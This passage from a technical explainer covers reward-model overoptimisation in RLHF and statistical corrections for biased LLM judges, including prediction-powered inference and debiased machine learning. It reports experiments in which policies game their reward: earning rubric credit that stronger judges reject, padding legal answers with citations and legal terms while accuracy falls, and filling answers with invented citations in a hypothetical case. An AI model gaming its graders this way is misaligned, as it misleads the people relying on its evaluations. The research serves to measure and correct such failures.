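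Both formulas use KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. This works within one method but not between methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach either the same gain or the same amount of overoptimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows only with $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

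KL divergence counts every change in the response distribution, whether or not it affects quality. A policy that switches from British to American spelling moves away from the initial policy, but both scores may stay the same. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts some methods more than others.

The methods look more alike when we compare them at equal proxy scores, but some differences remain. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

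The experiments also cast doubt on whether a KL penalty reduces the distortion. With a penalty, policies reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no measurably higher gold score, so the distortion at that divergence was larger. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

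### How much preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired them off to get up to 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, all from two prompts.

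For each trained proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. They then examined how this peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$. The table gives the share of variance that four formulas explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. Each formula had two free constants and was fitted to ten trained models.

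| Formula for the peak gain | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $a + b\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $a + b\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $a + bM$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For this proxy, they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish partly because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a straight line in $\log M$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the two larger proxies, and with noiseless labels the difference is statistically significant.

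The preference for the square root comes from theory. In the researchers' model of independent normal rewards, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The previous section gave the part of this limit that comes from the data. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the limit. Their construction takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair of them once, and then picks the best-ranked response from a random subset small enough to respect the KL limit.

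The formula implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with $\log M$. A smaller allowance wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one adds risk without raising the achievable gain. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41%.

This theory explains why the true gain stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the ideal Bayesian estimate discussed earlier, whose average score matches the average true reward even after optimisation. Further optimisation against it can therefore fail to raise the true reward, but can't lower it. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from differences between a trained neural network and this ideal.

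The constants $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, so the fits test the shape of the curve but not the height of the limit. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses according to the exponential of their proxy scores. This gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n, but it can't produce the new kinds of response that a policy may discover in training.

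### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A proxy reward model fails on responses unlike those in its training data, so an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Developers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a forecast of the benefit. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and that distances and gains add up. The total gain is then

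$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This forecast must fail for large $k$ because the formula breaks down at very short distances.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main proxy reward models 70 million and their gold model 7 billion. In each round, they collected the gold model's preferences on responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence,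 and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much narrower. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant they tried.

Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This variant also used the most data, which may explain part of its advantage. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse at high KL divergence, which suggests that fresh responses help even without more data. Averaging the proxies from different rounds helped little with 70-million-parameter models, but with 160 million parameters it came close to the result of training on all rounds.

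Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When a round continued from the previous round's policy, that policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved. In the third and fourth rounds, the policy's average gold score did not exceed the starting level.

Retraining the reward model can also make the problem worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy determines the reward model's next training set. Standard methods ignore this influence and treat the reward model as fixed during each round. In simulations with small neural networks, the resulting feedback loop was especially likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent the true outcome.

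This can happen in the earlier length example, where the reward model was a straight line, the true outcome was $L - (L^2-1)/4$ for an answer of length $L$, and training with $\beta = 0.25$ moved the average length to 4 with no true gain. Refitting the line to the new responses alone gives a slope of −1, because longer answers are worse around a length of 4. Optimising the original policy against this new line moves the average length to −4 and the true outcome to −8. Another round moves the length to 12 and the outcome to −24. The true outcome gets worse with each refit, even though each line is the best possible fit to the latest responses.

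A reward model that included $L^2$ would have matched the true outcome exactly, and the first round would have raised the average outcome to about 1.06. Wolf and colleagues saw no runaway failure when they restarted from the original policy, probably because even their small neural networks could represent much more than a straight line. A strong KL penalty also prevents this failure. In the length example, the rounds converge whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5.

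### Panels and answer keys as the reference

The reference can also be a panel of models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain. During training, a language model judged which items the answer contained, and the reward was those items' share of the total weight. The panel scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

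The researchers measured how often the policy gained credit it did not deserve. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Newly credited weight that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
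| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. Undeserved credit rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which agrees with the earlier finding that policy size has little effect on overoptimisation.

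The panel used the same rubric as the training grader, so it could find only errors in applying that rubric. The researchers therefore also asked the three models to compare answers without it. For the medical policy trained with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

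For some tasks, an answer key can replace the gold model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written reward formula that counted case citations, legal terms and words. During training, the average reward from this formula rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero.

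The average true reward barely moved, even though accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Before training, 50% of responses were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were correct and 4% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. The drop in wrong answers nearly offset the drop in correct ones.

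The set-up may have caused part of the collapse. The formula rewarded responses longer than the 256-token limit, and the instructions put the answer last, so the limit may have cut off the answer. The experiment also used only one random seed. Because the reward was not trained on preferences, the results are weak evidence of how fast a learned reward model would fail. The two rewards also have different units, so subtracting one from the other would not give the distortion $B$.

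### What a stand-in cannot reveal

A gold model makes mistakes too. If $G$ is its score and $Y$ is the outcome that people actually care about, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f - Y] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f - G] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[G - Y].$$

A gold-model experiment measures only the first term on the right. Suppose the gold model adds 0.3 to any response that cites a source, whether or not the source exists. A proxy trained on its labels may learn to do the same. Optimisation would then fill the responses with invented citations, and the experiment would not detect the resulting distortion because both models overrate them equally. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and human intent. They also warn that the results may not carry over to real settings because of similarities between the reward models.

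Using several judges solves less of this problem than it might seem to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If $k$ judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

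$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. However many judges with this correlation we add, the panel never exceeds $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. A test on pairs of chatbot responses gave a similar result.

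*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, also found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 across families. Its panel still beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the full panel. If error correlations are also 0.34 to 0.39 in rubric grading, a panel of three models from different developers is equivalent to about 1.7 to 1.8 independent judges.

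Synthetic labels are also more orderly than human ones. In the first gold-model experiments, they contained no mistakes. Aouad and colleagues added random mistakes that reversed about a third of the labels, most often on close calls. These mistakes are independent, so more data averages them out. Human raters differ from one another in consistent ways and can repeatedly make the same mistake about the same kind of response. They may also be misled by a policy that has learned to sound convincing, whereas a gold model's scoring rule never changes.

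Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on about 3,200 judgements in each subject. They used a measure that averages performance on passed and failed criteria, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training grader 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This supports the finding that the weak grader gave undeserved credit. But the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, and their agreement with the panel may differ on answers from a policy trained to satisfy a grader.

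## How can a small set of true labels correct an average score?

The distortion is an average over a policy's responses, so evaluators can estimate it from a random sample of those responses. They collect true outcomes for the sample, calculate each residual, and add the mean residual to the average score. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors proposed this method, called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), in 2023.

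### The basic correction

Draw $N$ responses from the policy $\pi$ and score them. Then draw $n$ more from the same policy, on prompts from the same source, and obtain both the score $f_i$ and the true outcome $Y_i$ for each. With $\tilde f_j$ for the scores in the large sample, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The first average has expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$ and the second has expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$. These expectations add up to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$, the policy's true value $V(\pi)$, so the estimate is unbiased.

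This proof does not require the score to be accurate, so the estimate would be right on average even if the reward model returned random numbers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions fail to improve precision but do not make the inference invalid.

The proof requires a score fixed before anyone used the labels. If evaluators calibrate the score by isotonic regression on the same $n$ labels, the mean residual is zero by construction and the correction does nothing. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version for predictions trained on the labels.

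Because the two samples are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

Suppose 10,000 scored responses average 0.80, and 400 separately drawn labelled responses have a mean residual of −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The corrected estimate is $0.80 - 0.15 = 0.65$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, they contribute $0.09/10{,}000 = 0.000009$ to the variance, and the residuals contribute $0.16/400 = 0.0004$. The standard error is therefore 0.020, nearly all of it from the 400 labelled responses, and the 95% interval is 0.65 ± 0.04.

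If each true outcome is a yes or a no, the labels alone would give an estimate almost as precise as the corrected one. A yes/no outcome with mean 0.65 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35} = 0.477$, so 400 labels give ± 0.047. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with labels alone would take about 556 labels, so the 10,000 scores improve precision about as much as roughly 156 more labels would.

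### Label budgets

With plenty of scored responses, a 95% interval of half-width $h$ requires about $(1.96\,s/h)^2$ labels, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If $s = 0.40$, a half-width of 0.04 requires 384 labels, 0.02 about 1,540, and 0.01 over 6,000. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy as a check, which would give half-widths of 0.11 to 0.055. That is enough to detect a distortion of 0.15 but not one of 0.03.

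Measuring a gain from training takes more labels. The reward model distorts the two policies' scores differently, so each policy needs its own labels, and the variances add again. With 400 labels for each policy, the interval for the difference is about ± 0.056, which is too wide to distinguish a true gain of 0.05 from zero. Labelling both policies' answers to the same prompts usually narrows the interval, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel.

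Scoring more responses soon stops helping. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 30 human-labelled shopping queries to estimate the share of relevant products among the top four search results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, equivalent to having about 48 labelled queries instead of 30. Judging 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error. The 60,000 judgements cost $946, so 3,000 would have cost about $47.

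In a live search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements to rank three variants. The uncorrected judgements overrated all three and did not distinguish between them. Correcting the estimates with the human labels produced a ranking that a test on real customers confirmed.

### Why a weak score saves few labels

Subtracting a score from the outcome removes variation only if the two move together. Otherwise it adds the score's own variation:

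$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - f) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f).$$

The residuals vary more than the outcomes whenever $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is below one half. This ratio is the slope of the best straight line for predicting the outcome from the score. If the outcome improves by less than half a point on average for each one-point increase in the score, basic PPI is less precise than ignoring the scores.

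Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat V_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are averages over the labelled sample and $\bar f_N$ is the average score in the large sample. If the labelled responses happen to score lower than usual, they are probably a little worse than usual, and the formula raises the estimate to compensate. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives basic PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain average of the labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, because $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ have the same expectation.

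The weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and outcome. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the scores save a share $\rho^2$ of the labels. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% and one of 0.3 only 9%.

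Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weight in simulations with standard normal outcomes and scores equal to the outcome plus noise. The formulas give these variances for their three noise levels, with labels alone counting as 1 and an unlimited supply of scored responses:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Basic PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

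In the simulations, tuned PPI was essentially never worse than the better of the two alternatives, and it clearly beat both at the middle noise level.

In practice, evaluators must estimate $\lambda^*$ from the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that estimating it loses no precision in the limit of many labels, but with a few dozen labels the estimated weight is noisy and can introduce a small bias.

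Optimisation against the score can eliminate these savings. In the earlier length example, the score is the answer's length, and the true outcome falls once answers get too long. Under the reference policy, the squared correlation is 0.89, so using the score reduces the number of labels needed by 89%. After training with $\beta = 0.5$, the true outcome is at its peak, and the correlation between outcome and score is zero. The tuned weight is then zero, and basic PPI would need nine times as many labels as the plain average.

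The covariance formula given earlier implies something similar for any score under the exact solution. When the true outcome is at its peak, the covariance between the outcome and the score among responses to the same prompt averages zero over the prompts. The score can then reduce the number of true labels needed only by predicting which prompts the policy answers well.

### The older correction for yes/no judgements

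Many judges simply accept or reject each response. Such a judge has two error rates, which epidemiologists describe with two terms from medical screening. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. If a share $V$ of the responses is correct, the judge accepts a share

$$p = V q_1 + (1 - V)(1 - q_0).$$

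Solving for $V$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$V = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of a policy's responses, the corrected accuracy is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.50$. The same judge would overstate any accuracy below 0.75 and understate any accuracy above it.

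The denominator is *Youden's index*, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies every error in the estimated rates, so the interval gets very wide as $J$ approaches zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. In simulations of this judge with 1,000 test responses and 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried, whereas intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, their intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

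However, a valid interval can still be a poor use of labels. These are the half-widths of 95% intervals for the judge above, with a true accuracy of 0.50, 200 labelled responses and an unlimited number of judged ones:

| Method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.069 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.089 |
| Basic PPI | 0.060 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.055 |

The older correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge would. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no direct use of the fact that about half of the labelled responses were correct.

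Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. Even at 0.90, the correction helps only when the true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

### Which correction is most precise?

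In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the ranking in this table holds generally. For yes/no outcomes and a randomly chosen labelled sample, basic PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity–specificity correction, unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI's large-sample variance is no larger than basic PPI's and is the smallest that any regular estimator can achieve.

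Two other methods tie with tuned PPI. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of $V$, $q_0$ and $q_1$ that best fit all the data. The other replaces each verdict with the share of correct responses among labelled responses that received that verdict, then adds the mean residual.

In simulations with 2,000 responses, 1% to 10% of them labeled, tuned PPI gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than basic PPI did. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the sensitivity–specificity intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

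Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per rival as labels.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.76–0.96 |
| Basic PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned PPI and the two equivalent methods | 0.27–0.30 |

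An interval 0.76 wide barely constrains a win rate. The tuned intervals are not impressive either, since 41 to 49 labels alone would give a 90% interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were too weak to help, with estimated values of $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. By the $\rho^2$ rule, those values would save between 2% and 22% of the labels even under ideal conditions.

When a score can take more than two values, its relationship to the outcome may not be linear. Chen and colleagues simulated ratings from 1 to 3 with a curved relationship to quality. Every correction kept its coverage, but estimating the average outcome separately at each rating gave narrower intervals than tuned PPI. Estimating separately at each rating amounts to calibrating the score under the policy in question before adding the mean residual.

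### What must stay the same

All of these guarantees assume that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same policy and the same kind of prompts. Labels for a new policy are expensive, so it is tempting to reuse old ones. Each method then relies on a different quantity staying the same, as Lee and colleagues set out:

| Method | What must be equal in the labelled and the judged data |
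|---|---|
| Labels alone | The share of correct responses |
| Basic PPI | The mean residual, and so the distortion |
| Conditional calibration | The share correct among accepted responses, and the share correct among rejected ones |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The share of correct responses accepted, and the share of wrong ones rejected |

*Conditional calibration* replaces each verdict with the share of correct responses among the labelled responses that received it, and adds no residual. It is the equivalent of a calibration curve for yes/no verdicts.

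Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity–specificity correction because a change in the policy's accuracy alone doesn't bias it. Suppose the labels come from a policy that is right 25% of the time, the new policy is right 50% of the time, and the judge has the same error rates for both. The judge accepts 45% of the old policy's responses, so the mean residual is $0.25 - 0.45 = -0.20$. It accepts 60% of the new policy's responses, so basic PPI gives $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$, which is 0.10 too low. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives the correct 0.50.

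The judge's error rates stay fixed if the new policy gives more correct responses of the same kinds as before. Training against the judge can change these rates, because it favours responses the judge accepts, including wrong ones. In the extreme case, a policy learns to get every response accepted. The judge's sensitivity for that policy is 1 and its specificity is 0, whatever they were before.

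Best-of-4 already shows the problem. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a reference policy that is right half the time on every prompt. The judge accepts 60% of the responses, and 75% of the accepted ones are correct. Now draw four responses and return an accepted one if there is any. The judge accepts $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97.4%, of the returned responses. With labels from the reference policy, the methods give:

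| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 0.974 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.124 |
| Basic PPI | 0.874 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.734 |
| True accuracy | 0.734 |

The older correction gives an impossible accuracy of 112%, because the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.08. Conditional calibration is exactly right because best-of-n doesn't change the mix of responses at each verdict, as with any correctly calibrated score. Tuned PPI with the old labels would give the same result here.

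Conditional calibration would also fail if training changed that mix, as it did in the earlier example of solid and padded answers. Training against the judge can break any assumption in the table, and labels from the earlier policy alone cannot show which ones failed.

Labeling a random sample of the trained policy's own responses makes all of these quantities equal by design, apart from sampling error. But the judge then saves fewer labels. In the best-of-4 example, its verdicts would save 37.5% of the labels for the reference policy but only 5% for the returned responses, because it accepts nearly all of those responses.

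### Sharing one model's labels with another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answer key supplies the true outcomes. The judges saw each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and had to decide whether it led to the correct choice.

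In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large, one of the two judges, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Its verdicts gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Source of labels | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | None | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
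| Sensitivity and specificity | Both models | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| Tuned PPI | Both models | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The correction with shared labels named the wrong winner with great confidence, and its error was larger than that of the raw verdicts. Fiedler derives a formula for this bias. If the labels come from model B, the estimated accuracy of model A is off by

$$\frac{V_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1 - V_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B},$$

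where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B. In this case the formula gives about −0.46 for Gemma. Any method that shares labels in this way must divide by $J$, and tuned PPI becomes identical to the sensitivity–specificity correction if evaluators adapt it for this purpose.

Tuned PPI with labels from both models found the right winner, but its interval narrowly missed the true lead of 0.048. The interval missed it again with twice as many labels. These results come from one random split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, so bad luck in that split may explain both misses.

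Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values. Reporting these values would have clearly warned readers in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the correction with shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Raw verdicts can also look more accurate than they are when their errors cancel. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, so the estimated difference between the models was almost exactly right.

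Fiedler compared two separately developed models that had not been optimised against the judges. If error rates differ this much without such optimisation, there is little reason to expect them to stay fixed when training rewards a model for outputs the judge approves.

### Bounding the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that if the judge's error rates were known exactly, each judged response would add as much information as $\rho^2$ of a true label. For the judge in the worked example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 10,000 judged responses would add as much information as 3,750 labels. When the rates have to be estimated from 200 labels, the same 10,000 responses add only about as much as 115 labels.

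Shen and colleagues seek a compromise by requiring only that the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates lie within plausible bounds. They estimate how often a model fails, so a positive verdict from their judge means a failure. Their method finds the failure rate and the permitted values of the judge's two rates that together make the data most likely.

The method sets the ranges from the labelled data. It first treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the labels and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. For example, if the judge flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures, the method restricts the judge's true-positive rate to between about 0.67 and 0.87. More labels narrow the range.

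On a dataset of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot responses, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them. A version that sets separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

Wrong bounds create a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which each rate's bounds shrink to a single assumed value. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 20% of good responses. It then flags 26% of all responses. An evaluator who assumes a false-positive rate of 25%, and has far more verdicts than labels, will estimate the failure rate as $(0.26 - 0.25)/(0.80 - 0.25)$, or about 2%. When failures are rare, errors in the false-positive rate matter most, because most responses are good.

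In the experiments, the bounds came from the same labels as the estimate, a case the theory does not cover. The method also assumes that one model produced both the labelled and the judged responses. Bounds from before training could easily exclude the true rates afterwards. In the best-of-4 example, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepted rose from 30% to 92%.

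## Why must a learned correction be tested on data it was not fitted to?

The corrections in the previous section assume that evaluators fixed the score before they used the labels. In practice, evaluators often use the same labels to fit a calibrator, the model that turns raw scores into calibrated ones, and then to measure its residuals. A calibrator flexible enough to memorise those labels has zero residuals on them, so the estimated distortion is zero however large the true distortion is.

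In the earlier example, 10,000 responses had an average score of 0.80 and a true value of 0.65. Suppose evaluators fine-tune the reward model on their 400 labelled responses until it reproduces every label, but its scores for other responses don't improve. The 10,000 scores still average 0.80. The mean residual on the labelled responses has gone from −0.15 to zero, so the "corrected" estimate is 0.80 ± 0.006.

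Reusing labels can also make a confidence interval too narrow without biasing the estimate. Suppose a calibrator predicts each response's outcome by copying that of the most similar labelled response, but measures similarity using features unrelated to quality. Each labelled response is most similar to itself, so all residuals are again zero. The average prediction is now a weighted average of the 400 labels, which is unbiased but has a standard error of at least 0.024 for yes/no outcomes. The usual formula includes only the variation among the 10,000 predictions and gives a standard error of 0.005, so its 95% interval contains the true value at most about 30% of the time.

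Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar failure in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*. They estimated an effect whose true value was zero, using a method that first had to predict one variable from 200 others, only six of which mattered. They made the prediction with boosted trees, a flexible method that sums many small decision trees. When they fitted the trees and estimated the effect on the same 1,000 observations, the estimates averaged 0.37, and none of the 1,000 simulated 95% intervals contained zero. When they used separate parts of the data for the two steps, the estimates averaged −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

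Reusing the fitting data often does less damage. Zrnic and Candès used satellite images and between 319 and 957 labelled plots to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. When they trained a model on all the labels and computed residuals on the same plots, their 90% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, but the shortfall shrank as they added labels.

### Overfitting and regularisation

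Ahrens and colleagues distinguish this *overfitting bias* from *regularisation bias*, which occurs because flexible methods limit how closely they fit the data. With few labels, pulling predictions towards a simple default makes them less erratic but systematically wrong.

Suppose short answers have an average outcome of 0.30 and long ones 0.80. A calibrator that moves each prediction two fifths of the way towards a default of 0.55 gives 0.40 for short answers and 0.70 for long ones. If 80% of a policy's answers are long, its true average outcome is 0.70, but its average calibrated score is 0.64.

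On fresh labels, this error appears as a mean residual of $0.2 \times (-0.10) + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.06$, and adding it gives the correct 0.70. The residual correction is therefore needed because regularisation can bias the calibrator, and the residuals must be computed on labels the calibrator has not used because it can also overfit.

### Debiased machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) combined these two remedies into a general method. The method separates the *target*, the number the analyst wants, from the *nuisance functions*, which the analyst estimates only because the target cannot be estimated without them.

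Here the target is the policy's true value $V = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$. Let $S$ be the calibrator's inputs for one response, such as its raw score and length, and let $L$ be 1 if the response has a label and 0 if not. There are two nuisance functions:

$$\mu(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y \mid S], \qquad e(S) = P(L = 1 \mid S).$$

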